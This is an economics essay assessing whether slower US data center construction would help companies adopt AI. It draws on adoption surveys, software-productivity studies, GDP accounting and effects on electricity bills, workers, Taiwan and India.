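Mohamed El-Erian, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, cited a Google study in a September column for Project Syndicate and wrote that AI's diffusion "has been very broad" but "rather shallow". He thinks much of AI's potential to raise productivity remains untapped because it isn't yet deeply integrated into how people work.

Nearly all the evidence supports calling AI use "shallow." Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, using data available in the summer, found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. "Broad" describes employees more accurately than businesses. About half of American workers have used AI in their jobs, but three-quarters of businesses said they hadn't used it in the previous two weeks or didn't know whether they had.

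El-Erian and Rajan describe a similar gap between what AI can do and what companies do with it, but they worry about different things. El-Erian thinks the economy needs the productivity gains because of its slow growth and heavy debts, and he treats uneven adoption as a risk. He writes that the industry's leaders want policymakers to do more to support adoption. Rajan sees an advantage in a slower rollout. The surveys don't show which of them is right, because a company with shallow adoption might need either more time or more encouragement.

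### Chatbot users and programmers

OpenAI announced in its September 2026 *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This seems at first to contradict Rajan, since a technology with that many users is not struggling to spread among consumers.

In the United States, 62 percent of adults had adopted generative AI for work or personal life by May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of these users used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A weekly user may ask only one question a week, and many of those questions have nothing to do with a job. People can also start using a chatbot in a minute, without permission from a lawyer or a connection to a payment system. Fast consumer adoption is therefore weak evidence of adoption by companies, although it does mean that many employees already know how to use AI.

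Software is a more serious exception. About two in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organization was scaling coding agents, rising to 31 percent at the larger ones. Nearly a third said their organization had decided not to buy some software product or feature because it could build its own with agents. Programming suits agents because they can run the code to see whether it works, which they can't do with a marketing strategy. Rajan had already made an exception for software in May, so this doesn't contradict him, but it shows that companies can adopt advanced AI quickly when the task suits it.

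Heavy use by programmers also weakens the argument that slow adoption means wasted compute. Suppose that 90 employees at a company each use 10,000 tokens a day by chatting with an AI model, while 10 programmers run agents that use 10 million tokens a day each. The programmers account for 99 percent of the company's use, but a survey of daily users would count all 100 people equally. A small share of companies, or of their staff, could therefore keep many data centers busy. Allen similarly notes that token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI.

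### Was Rajan right about companies?

Rajan is right that small businesses have been slow to adopt AI of any kind, but less so about large ones. A rate of 25 percent nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared is low for a product that costs little to try. At businesses with 250 or more employees, though, the rate rose by about 10 percentage points between February and October, which is hard to call slow.

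The evidence on daily use supports Rajan for now. Five out of six American employees don't use AI every day, and two good surveys gave similar estimates last winter. If daily use doubles again in the next year, his claim will be much weaker by 2028, when most of the construction delays take effect.

Rajan's claim is strongest for whole tasks handed over to AI, although the data on these are the poorest. Outside software and the largest companies, very few businesses had let AI take over more than a handful of tasks last winter, and later surveys give no sign that this has become common. This measure also matters most to his argument, because a company that only uses AI to edit emails has little to rethink, while one about to give an agent access to its customers' accounts has a lot to get right first.

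## Does a slowdown help companies use AI better?

Low adoption alone can't show that slower data center growth is good for companies. Rajan also needs a reason to think that companies would use the extra time to do something useful that they wouldn't otherwise do.

### Three ways a slowdown could help

A slowdown could lead companies to reorganize their work before they buy more AI. In September the head of Nasscom, India's technology industry association, estimated that Indian companies would have 5 to 10 years of implementation work even if AI innovation stopped that day, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). Nasscom's members would earn money from much of that work, so the estimate may be too high. Even two or three years of work would be enough for Rajan's argument, because a bank that can't connect today's model to its payment records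 would have the same problem with next year's.

Workers could also use the time to retrain, as Rajan hoped in May when he wrote about labor-augmenting uses of AI. But by August, according to Business Today's *'AI Jobocalypse'* (2026), he expected the transition to be gradual even in Indian IT services and back offices, which he considers at risk. If workers will have years to adjust anyway, a data center slowdown helps them less.

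Finally, AI developers could turn from bigger models to more useful products. MacCarthy and Klaus think that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and that the hard part is fitting them into a company's processes. They point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model at the time, leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers may avoid Fable 5 for its price rather than because they have no use for its abilities, and 11 percent of fast-growing revenue is still a growing amount.

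MacCarthy and Klaus say the labs are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a year. Training a bigger model costs $6 billion and takes $8 billion of business from a rival that doesn't train one. A lab that trains alone ends up with $12 billion, and its rival with $2 billion. If both train, neither takes business from the other and each ends up with $4 billion. Whatever the other lab does, a lab makes $2 billion more by training, so both train, even though each would have $10 billion if neither did.

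Scarcer data centers raise the cost of training. In this example, once a new model costs more than $8 billion, neither lab gains by training it, and both can put their compute into inference, which already brings in the revenue. But if the cost rises only from $6 billion to $7 billion, both labs still train new models and end up poorer. A small shortage might therefore fail to redirect the labs, especially if they believe the winner of the race will take much more than one year's business.

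MacCarthy and Klaus also cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash might protect AI companies from overbuilding. If the industry can support 100 new data centers and plans 1,000, local opposition could prevent some of the excess. But voters don't choose which projects to block based on demand for compute, so they could easily stop a useful data center and leave a speculative one alone.

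### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the standard explanation of why companies can see little benefit for years after adopting an important technology. It looks at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which change work across most of the economy. A company that buys computers also has to design new processes, train its staff and teach its managers to run things differently. These are investments, because they cost money now and pay off later, but national accounts mostly don't record them that way.

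Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $20 million of services a year, or $200,000 each. The company takes 10 of them off their usual work for two years to clean up its records and train their colleagues. Sales fall to $18 million a year, so measured productivity drops 10 percent, to $180,000 per employee. If the work of those 10 people is worth $2 million a year to the company in the long run, the company is producing as much as before, but statisticians don't count the better records and better-trained staff as output.

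In the third year, the 10 employees return to their old work and the company produces $24 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, from $180,000 to $240,000. The statistics overstate the improvement because some of the extra output comes from two years of unrecorded investment. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

The productivity dip can last a long time. Factories took about a generation to benefit fully from electricity because engineers had to redesign factory layouts. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The effects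 of AI were small but growing at that time.

Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied the same idea to current AI in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Lenzu expects companies to first spend heavily on reorganization, data and integration, which can raise their costs before AI makes them more productive.

The J-curve is good support for Rajan's view that adoption takes years, but much weaker support for a slowdown, because productivity recovers only if companies make the investments. A company that responds to a slowdown by putting off its reorganization will have the same dip in productivity later.

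It is also hard to tell the bottom of a J-curve from a technology that disappoints. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. That could mean companies are still investing, or that they have already had most of the benefit.

### A company that tried to double its output

Programmers are the best group to study for bottlenecks, because they have used advanced AI longer than almost anyone else and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (sets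 of code changes submitted for approval) per engineer. The study covered 196,212 pull requests.

The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. It used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group, to remove trends that affected everyone. This is better than comparing users with non-users, because early users were already much more productive before they had AI.

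The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed very little when the order went out. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and then kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the original level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

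The gains varied widely. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26 percent, and light users gained nothing. AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects started since 2022. In older code, which Rajan's bank probably has a lot of, the estimated gain was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

The developers' colleagues then had to check this work. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a human wrote any comments fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI took over much of the checking, and the share of pull requests it reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise,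 which is reassuring, but this measure would miss many kinds of damage that take longer to appear.

This was close to a best case, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so some may have used it heavily because they were already having a productive year. Some of the researchers' alternative methods gave a much smaller effect. Pull requests also measure only activity, and any one of them may be worth a great deal or nothing to a customer.

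### More code, few more releases

In a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further toward the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and records of when those developers started using AI tools. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when far fewer people had AI, and compared what happened next.

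The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, later agents write code while the programmer watches, and the newest agents work alone until they finish a task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding independent ones brought it to 180 percent. The effect shrinks at each later stage of software development.

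| Stage of the work | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where a bank or insurer would see many of the benefits.

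They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human work such as reviewing and testing. If AI multiplies the amount of code arriving at a stage by A and the human work stays the same, the stage's output rises by this factor:

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the incoming code, and σ measures how easily code can substitute for human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is very low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one-half, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by only 21 percent, and output at a similar stage after that by 9 percent. Ten times as much code raises output at the first of these stages by 26 percent, and even an unlimited amount would raise it barely more.

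In both studies, AI ran into limits that more data centers wouldn't directly remove, such as experienced reviewers' limited time, old code, and customers who didn't need another app. This fits the view that companies have to reorganize before more AI helps them much.

But the studies also give evidence against a pause. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for all three generations of tools. If AI had stopped improving in 2024 because existing models seemed good enough, companies would have missed most of that gain. AI reviewers, which need computing power, also relieved part of the human bottleneck at He's company. In the model, the limit on output disappears if AI can do the human's part of every stage.

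He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three new models came out. This gives MacCarthy and Klaus at most weak support. Few developers were still working without AI by then, so the comparison is imprecise, and it can't detect improvements that reached everyone at the same time.

### What waiting is worth

A company that doesn't know whether an AI project will work can be right to wait, even when the project looks profitable on average. Suppose an insurer can spend $10 million on a claims-handling system. The system is equally likely to turn out to be worth $16 million or $6 million, plus whatever it saves in the first year.

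If the insurer starts now, the system is worth $11 million on average, so the insurer gains $1 million plus the first year's savings. If it waits a year to learn which kind of project it has, it builds only the good one, for a profit of $6 million. With even odds of a good project, the expected profit is $3 million a year from now, or about $2.7 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. Waiting is better if the first year's savings are below about $1.7 million.

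The advantage comes entirely from avoiding the $4 million loss on a bad project, so its size depends on how much the insurer learns. Suppose the evidence it collects during the year is right only three times out of four. The project is worth $13.5 million on average when the evidence is favorable and $8.5 million when it is unfavorable, so the insurer builds only when the evidence is favorable.

| What the insurer learns by waiting a year | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if first-year savings are below |
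|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.9 million | never |
| Evidence that is right three times in four | $1.6 million | $0.6 million |
| The true value | $2.7 million | $1.7 million |

### Companies can already wait

The insurer can make this calculation whether or not data center construction slows, and the adoption surveys suggest that most companies have already been waiting. A slowdown helps the insurer only if it reduces the losses from waiting or gives the insurer better information.

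A slowdown could reduce the cost of waiting by easing competition. Suppose that if the insurer waits, a rival that starts now will take $2 million of its business. Waiting is then worth only $0.7 million, less than the $1 million from starting immediately, even before counting the first year's savings. Both insurers might start too early because each fears losing business to the other. If a slowdown persuaded both to wait, neither would lose the $2 million, and each could take the year to find out whether the project works.

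Some employers feel pressure to hurry. He and his colleagues mention that the online shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. They also cite interviews suggesting that such orders can backfire when managers expect more of staff without giving them time to learn.

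A shortage of new data centers doesn't stop the rival insurer from using models already on sale. If those models are good enough for almost all business uses, as MacCarthy and Klaus believe, the rival can use one to handle insurance claims immediately, and the pressure remains. A slowdown eases competition most when companies are racing to use the next model, in which case current models must still lack something. The idea that a slowdown relieves competitive pressure therefore doesn't fit very well with the idea that current models are good enough.

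Rajan could reply that much of the pressure is psychological. An executive who expects a much better model every few months may rush into a bad project, or put off a good one because it will soon look out of date. That is plausible, and slower releases would help in both cases. A company could also learn more about the model it will be using next year by testing this year's.

But at the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' gains kept growing as they used AI more, even though three new frontier models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. Much of what they learned evidently carried over from one model to the next. An enthusiastic software company may cope with frequent releases better than a bank that needs months to approve each new system.

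### Companies learn by using AI

In the waiting example, the insurer learns the project's value after a year without doing anything. In practice, a company learns most about whether AI can handle its claims by having AI handle some of them. Suppose the insurer can run a small trial for $0.5 million that reveals the project's true value within the year. Waiting is then worth $2.2 million instead of $2.7 million, which is still far more than the $0.9 million from waiting a year and learning nothing.

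The same problem affects retraining. At the company with 802 developers, light users gained nothing from AI, so a year of barely using it would probably have taught staff very little. Job experience may matter too. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research on about 160,000 developers in which less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. More recent data show similar gains across most levels of seniority, so the disadvantage for less experienced programmers may have shrunk as the tools improved.

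Rajan's best reply is that companies can keep using AI while data center construction slows. An insurer, for example, can run a trial on a current model with very little compute, and its staff can practice on it every day. Companies can therefore keep learning during a slowdown, and one that uses the time for trials could benefit a lot. But it could run the same trials without a slowdown, so the slowdown helps only if it leaves companies less hurried or better informed than they would otherwise have been.

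### When compute is scarce

The most serious objection is that fewer data centers could make AI more expensive or harder to get, which would delay the adoption that Rajan wants. Companies that learn to use AI well also use much more of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on tokens for the main coding tool rose twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times over the same period.

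A company like that could probably afford the higher prices a shortage would bring. At $856 a month, a 50 percent price increase would cost about $5,100 a year per developer, a small fraction of a programmer's salary. The same increase could make a bank's chatbot lose money. If the chatbot saves the bank $1 for each customer it helps and uses 80 cents of compute, the bank gains 20 cents. After the increase, the compute costs $1.20 and the bank loses 20 cents. A shortage would therefore tend to limit AI to the programmers who already have it and delay the reliable bank chatbot that Rajan is waiting for.

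Some companies already ration AI in this way. MacCarthy and Klaus report that Goldman Sachs has barred employees other than engineers from using advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, expense and productivity. They also see companies moving from expensive frontier models to freely downloadable ones and sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it. They admit that this caution could undermine their proposal, since labs that concentrate on inference need customers who want to buy more of it.

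Rajan's defenders can answer that customers don't have to bear the whole shortage, since he suggested in May that labs could move compute from training to serving customers. If that happened, a slowdown in building might even make AI cheaper for companies for a while. But labs would have to compete less to build better models, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why they might not.

A modest price increase could also help companies use AI better. A company that pays more for tokens has a reason to find out which uses are worth the money, and routing simple tasks to small models frees compute for harder ones. Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, makes a similar argument about data center builders. He thinks the constraints on building are healthy for the boom because scarcer capital should go to better projects.

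Construction delays don't have to reduce adoption. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* (December 2025) predicted both data center delays and faster adoption in 2026. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it had reason to be optimistic, but adoption did grow. Data center capacity also grew, so 2026 was a weak test of what happens when companies run short of it.

Slower building could also make equipment and credit cheaper for other companies. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that data centers are crowding out other investment. When the economy is near full employment, companies that borrow heavily to build them compete with other borrowers for credit and push up interest rates. Ma reports that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a slower buildout to reduce inflation by easing demand for chips and other equipment, and to relieve some of the upward pressure on long-term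 interest rates. An insurer replacing its old claims system might then pay less for both the computers and the loan.

These savings would probably be small if building slows by only a few percent. Much of the cost of reorganizing is staff time, which a slowdown doesn't make cheaper unless it also weakens the job market. A company that needs a lot of inference could easily lose more from higher token prices than it saves on interest, while one that is still organizing its records might gain.

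## Who gains and who loses when the building slows?

Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that a fall in AI investment would probably take a few tenths of a percentage point off US economic growth and about 3 points off Taiwan's. The difference comes mostly from where the equipment is made. The firm's chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by around 10 percent in 2028, as Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. She doesn't expect a US recession.

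### How a data center counts toward growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers spend on a country's output. Statisticians subtract imports, because the spending totals include goods made abroad. When a company installs a Taiwanese server in Texas, US investment and US imports rise by the same amount, and US GDP doesn't change. The contribution of data center investment to growth is therefore roughly:

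share of GDP × growth rate of the investment × share made at home

Suppose the investment is worth 2 percent of GDP and grows by 30 percent in a year. It adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, or 0.3 points if half the equipment is imported.

The formula uses the growth of investment, not its level. If companies spend the same amount the next year, construction sites are as busy as before, but the contribution drops from 0.3 points to zero. If spending then falls 10 percent from its new level of about 2.6 percent of GDP, the decline subtracts 0.13 points.

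Redwood's estimates are almost the same as those in this example. She calculates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to US growth last year. A slowdown should therefore remove about that much, and a 10 percent fall in that investment would remove another 0.1 points.

Imports probably account for more than half of a data center's cost. The economist Jared Bernstein and Ron Bloom, who helped lead the Obama administration's rescue of the car industry, put chips and servers at 60 percent of the cost. They report in *The Data Center Pause We Need* (2026) that the United States imports well over 95 percent of the servers it installs. By those figures, at least 57 percent of the cost is imported, before counting any foreign equipment in the building itself.

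Some older estimates made the economy look far more dependent on AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. Growth was weak in that period, and the figure didn't subtract imports. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from EPI, a think tank close to the labor movement, found that the kinds of investment AI might increase contributed 0.76 percentage points to growth in the same months. They had contributed an average of 0.4 points between 2007 and 2019, so only about 0.35 points were above that average, again before subtracting imports.

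### The stock market matters more

Falling share prices could hurt US growth more than the construction slowdown itself, because people spend less when their investments lose value. Redwood thinks the past year's rally lifted GDP by around 0.4 percent, and that a selloff would lower it by a similar amount. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that each dollar of stock market wealth adds 2.7 cents to consumption. A $3 trillion loss, about what November's crash destroyed, would reduce spending by $81 billion, or roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP. For a much larger loss of $10 trillion, EPI estimates a reduction of 0.65 percent.

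Redwood's two effects together come to only 0.7 points, which an economy growing at around 2 percent could absorb. Her colleague Stephen Brown points out that data centers take a long time to build, so developers would probably finish current projects even as they planned fewer new ones. Technology companies haven't hired many people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

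Other forecasters are more worried, mainly because they consider a faster fall. Ana Galvao of Bloomberg simulated a 20 percent drop in US stocks combined with wider credit spreads, a sharp rise in uncertainty and a temporary halt to data center investment. In her simulation, US growth nearly stalled and world output was 1.3 percent lower in the first year, according to Yicai's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026). Aberdeen Investments would expect a US recession if an AI bubble burst, though that isn't its main forecast.

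Economists surveyed at the end of November mostly agree with Capital Economics for now. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that they most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and that they saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause. So they see little danger in the next year or two, but quite a lot if AI spending stops suddenly.

A slowdown caused only by permits would barely reduce US growth. In some forecasts, the shortfall in new capacity is about 4 percent. If investment worth 2.6 percent of GDP were 4 percent lower, and half of the equipment were imported, GDP would be about 0.05 percent smaller.

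### Taiwan, Korea and other suppliers

If American companies cancel $10 billion of Taiwanese servers, US GDP stays the same, but Taiwan, whose economy is much smaller, loses $10 billion of exports. Taiwan supplies the United States with roughly $86 billion a year of assembled data-processing equipment, by Bernstein and Bloom's count. Redwood expects growth next year to be about 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and 1 point lower in South Korea, with a further drag in 2028.

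How much an exporter loses also depends on how much of the work it does itself. Capital Economics estimates that Mexico keeps about a third of the value of its AI-related exports, and the rest pays for imported components. If Mexico lost $10 billion of orders, it would lose about $3.3 billion of its own output.

The risk to the wider region is harder to judge. AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, expected the region to grow 4.1 percent in 2026. It calculated that regional growth could drop to 2.5 percent in 2027 if AI investment growth fell back to its 2024 rate. That would be the weakest growth since the 1997 Asian financial crisis, excluding the pandemic, according to Yicai's *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (2026).

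Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, Chetan Ahya, is calmer. According to ifeng's *大摩首席经济学家：AI就算退潮，亚洲也扛得住* (2026), he said in August that Asia would have no problem if US AI spending in 2027 came to $1.2 trillion instead of the expected $1.4 trillion. A drop to $300 billion or $400 billion would be a major challenge, but he considered it very unlikely. Asia spends far more on energy alone than on AI and chips, which is somewhat reassuring for the region as a whole, but less so for Taiwan.

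### What the money could do instead

Subtracting data centers from GDP overstates the loss from a slowdown if their workers and money would go to other uses. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) criticizes people who remove data center construction from the growth figures while holding the rest of the economy fixed. Krugman has the most developed account of what would replace that construction.

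Krugman argues that borrowing for data centers raises interest rates, which leads other companies to invest less. Economists call this crowding out and usually attribute it to government borrowing. Other companies also compete with data centers for electricity, and a shortage of memory chips has raised costs for makers of cars and personal computers.

Higher interest rates hardly deter data center builders, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If rates rise from 6 to 7 percent, the yearly cost of buying and financing a chip that lasts five years goes up by less than 3 percent. For a building financed over 30 years, it goes up by 11 percent. Home builders will therefore cancel projects at rates that have little effect on a hyperscaler's plans.

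Crowding out happens only when the economy is near full employment. When many people are out of work, extra spending tends to raise other investment, because businesses have more customers. Crowding out also requires a shortage of foreign money. Other investment rose alongside technology investment in the 1990s boom, and Krugman thinks this was because foreigners financed much of the boom. He sees no sign of similar inflows this time.

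Rajan's main evidence is that technology investment has risen as a share of GDP since early 2023 while all other investment has fallen. A Pantheon analyst also found in February that US corporate investment in equipment would be shrinking without AI (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). But the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the decline in other investment. EPI blames tariffs, deportations, higher interest rates and uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence. If those other causes matter most, a data center slowdown won't bring back many factories.

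If Krugman is right, though, the replacement doesn't have to be very large. Suppose companies cut data center investment by $100 billion, half of it imported, so US output falls by $50 billion. If a tenth of what goes into a house is imported, about $56 billion of extra home building would make up the loss. But interest rates have to fall first, and a home builder may need a year or more to get started.

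This works well in a gradual slowdown when unemployment is low, but badly in a crash, because lenders who have just lost money on AI may not want to finance houses either, and people who have lost their jobs don't buy them.

### Electricity bills

Households would gain from slower growth in electricity demand, since data centers are a major reason the grid operator PJM's auction prices rose. The US buildout that Van Nieuwerburgh projects would use at least as much electricity as all American homes. A slower buildout would give power companies time to add supply.

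A slowdown mainly prevents future increases in household electricity bills. Those bills also cover power lines and substations, and these costs remain if a data center is cancelled. Suppose a utility builds lines and substations that cost its customers $100 million a year, and expects a new data center to pay $80 million of it. If a million households split the rest, each would pay $20 a year. If the developer cancels after the utility has finished the work, each household would pay $100 a year.

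Households therefore gain most when a project stops before the utility starts building. After that, their bills depend on the contract. If the developer must pay for the lines whether or not it uses them, the household bill stays at $20. A developer with few other assets might go bankrupt instead of paying, so the utility should also ask for a deposit.

Shareholders in power companies could lose too. The investment bank Jefferies has warned that excess data center capacity would hurt utilities that have bet on a sustained surge in demand, according to Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*. Those utilities would probably ask regulators to let them recover the money from their remaining customers.

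### Construction workers and local governments

Construction workers have the most direct interest in more data centers. Unions and building trade groups have warned that restrictions endanger thousands of jobs. Before the midterms, some threatened to withhold support from candidates who opposed data centers.

Bernstein and Bloom put labor at just under half the cost of building a typical data center, excluding the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply that the buildings and power infrastructure for one gigawatt cost about $13.7 billion, so workers might earn as much as $6 billion per gigawatt. A one-year moratorium postpones most of that income. But if the developer moves the project to another state, local electricians lose the work permanently unless they move too.

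Most pauses exempt sites already under construction, so the workers who lose out are mostly those who would have started in 2027 or 2028. Many could find other jobs if lower interest rates revived home building. But their skills would only partly fit that work, because data centers need many electricians and pipefitters, while houses need more carpenters and roofers.

Local governments lose tax revenue when a project is canceled, although they may have expected too much revenue from it. A county that charges 1 percent a year on the value of Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus would collect $82 million in the first year. About two-thirds of that value is computing equipment. If the equipment becomes worthless after five years and the owner doesn't replace it, the county would then collect only about $27 million a year. By then it may have borrowed to build a school, assuming the $82 million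 would continue.

In *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers*, Semler (2026) warns of a "Silicon Belt" of abandoned sites and broken tax promises. A slowdown could spare some counties that outcome. It also helps counties that still want data centers, because developers with fewer places to build have to offer better terms.

### A deal during the pause

Bernstein and Bloom want to use this bargaining power. In September, they supported a pause but thought its main value was the chance to negotiate an agreement among the companies building data centers, the unions and the surrounding communities.

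The unions would get project labor agreements, which set wages, benefits and work rules before construction begins and bind every contractor on the site. In return, the unions would promise not to strike and supply trained workers. Communities would get cheaper electricity and water, money for roads, substations and schools, and commitments to hire locally. An independent local body would monitor the promises, and companies that broke them would pay penalties. Over time, the government would encourage manufacturers to make more of the equipment in the United States.

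The labor agreement could be a good bargain for a developer. Labor on a 200-megawatt campus might cost up to $1.4 billion, so a 10 percent increase under the agreement would add up to about $140 million. But if investors require a 10 percent return, an $8.2 billion campus that is finished but can't open costs them $68 million a month. The agreement would pay for itself if it prevented about two months of delay. It wouldn't prevent delays caused by a missing transformer or gas pipeline, which have held up several large projects.

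The part of the deal that benefits communities is more vulnerable to competition between states. If Ohio demands cheap electricity for a data center's neighbors and Indiana doesn't, a developer can build in Indiana instead. The statewide pauses expected in Texas, Ohio and Georgia would make such moves harder. The deal probably depends on several large states asking for similar terms.

Domestic manufacturing would take longest. Bernstein and Bloom estimate that data center builders could spend more than $1 trillion on materials and equipment for the facilities over ten years, and perhaps $3 trillion on chips and servers. But the United States doesn't produce enough of the electrical steel and copper that transformers need, so a rule requiring domestic equipment could delay data centers further. It would also tie US growth more closely to AI. In the earlier example, if the imported share fell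 from half to a quarter, the investment would add 0.45 points to growth instead of 0.3, and the country would lose those 0.45 points when the investment stopped growing.

Like Rajan, they want AI to augment workers instead of displacing them, and they propose using the pause to write rules for AI. Under their deal, unions and local officials have to negotiate for the benefits, while Rajan puts more trust in what companies will do with the time.

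### India

Indian opinion is divided over whether a slowdown would help India. Sanjay Malhotra, who now has Rajan's old job as governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned in October that any slowdown in AI investment or earnings could trigger a sharp fall in asset prices. He listed stretched AI valuations among five major risks to the global financial system. But he also thought that such a fall in rich countries might send capital to India (Dey, 2026, *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing*).

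A slowdown could both hurt and help Indian shares, probably in that order. Investors in a panic tend to sell whatever they can, including Indian shares. Once they calm down, some may prefer a market like India's that depends less on AI. Malhotra also worries that rising bond yields abroad, which he attributes partly to borrowing for AI, will raise real interest rates in India. If a slowdown reduced that borrowing, Indian companies might pay less for loans.

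The brokerage Nuvama is more pessimistic. It thinks a fall in AI spending would weaken global demand and commodity prices, hold back Indian companies' revenue and slow lending. India's recovery is still too narrow to offset much of this, according to Webindia123's *AI capex slowdown could derail India's cyclical recovery, weigh on growth* (2026). The International Monetary Fund has also modelled a collapse of the AI boom, which cuts global growth by up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. Rich and poor countries would both suffer, according to ifeng's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). The IMF stresses that this scenario isn't a forecast.

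Sunil Bharti Mittal, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Bharti Enterprises, said in November that a slowdown in U.S. investment could give India room to attract data centers and other computing projects. EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026) puts India's installed capacity at about 1.6 gigawatts, up from less than 0.4 in 2020. The rating agency Crisil expects capacity that operators rent to customers to reach about 7.5 gigawatts by March 2030.

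India has so little data center capacity that even a few American projects would make a difference. If 30 percent of the US capacity that SemiAnalysis expected for 2028 is at risk, a tenth of that at-risk capacity would be about 1.9 gigawatts, more than India's current total.

Whether those projects come to India depends on why they left the United States. A developer that can't get a permit in Texas still has customers and might build in India, but one that has lost its financing because investors doubt AI's revenue won't build anywhere. India has its own problems with power, grid connections and approvals.

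Only some data center work can move that far. Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers: Benefits vs Costs and Risks*, points out that companies can train models wherever energy is cheap and plentiful, but inference has to run close to users when they need an immediate answer. India could therefore compete for American training runs, but an American bank's chatbot would probably run in or near the United States. Rajan has never thought that hosting other countries' data centers was enough for India, so he wouldn't necessarily welcome Mittal's success.

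CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) quotes analysts who consider the question secondary, because India isn't yet building frontier models and has more to gain or lose from how widely it uses AI. For most Indian companies, the price of tokens probably matters more than where the servers are.

### What the extra time has to be worth

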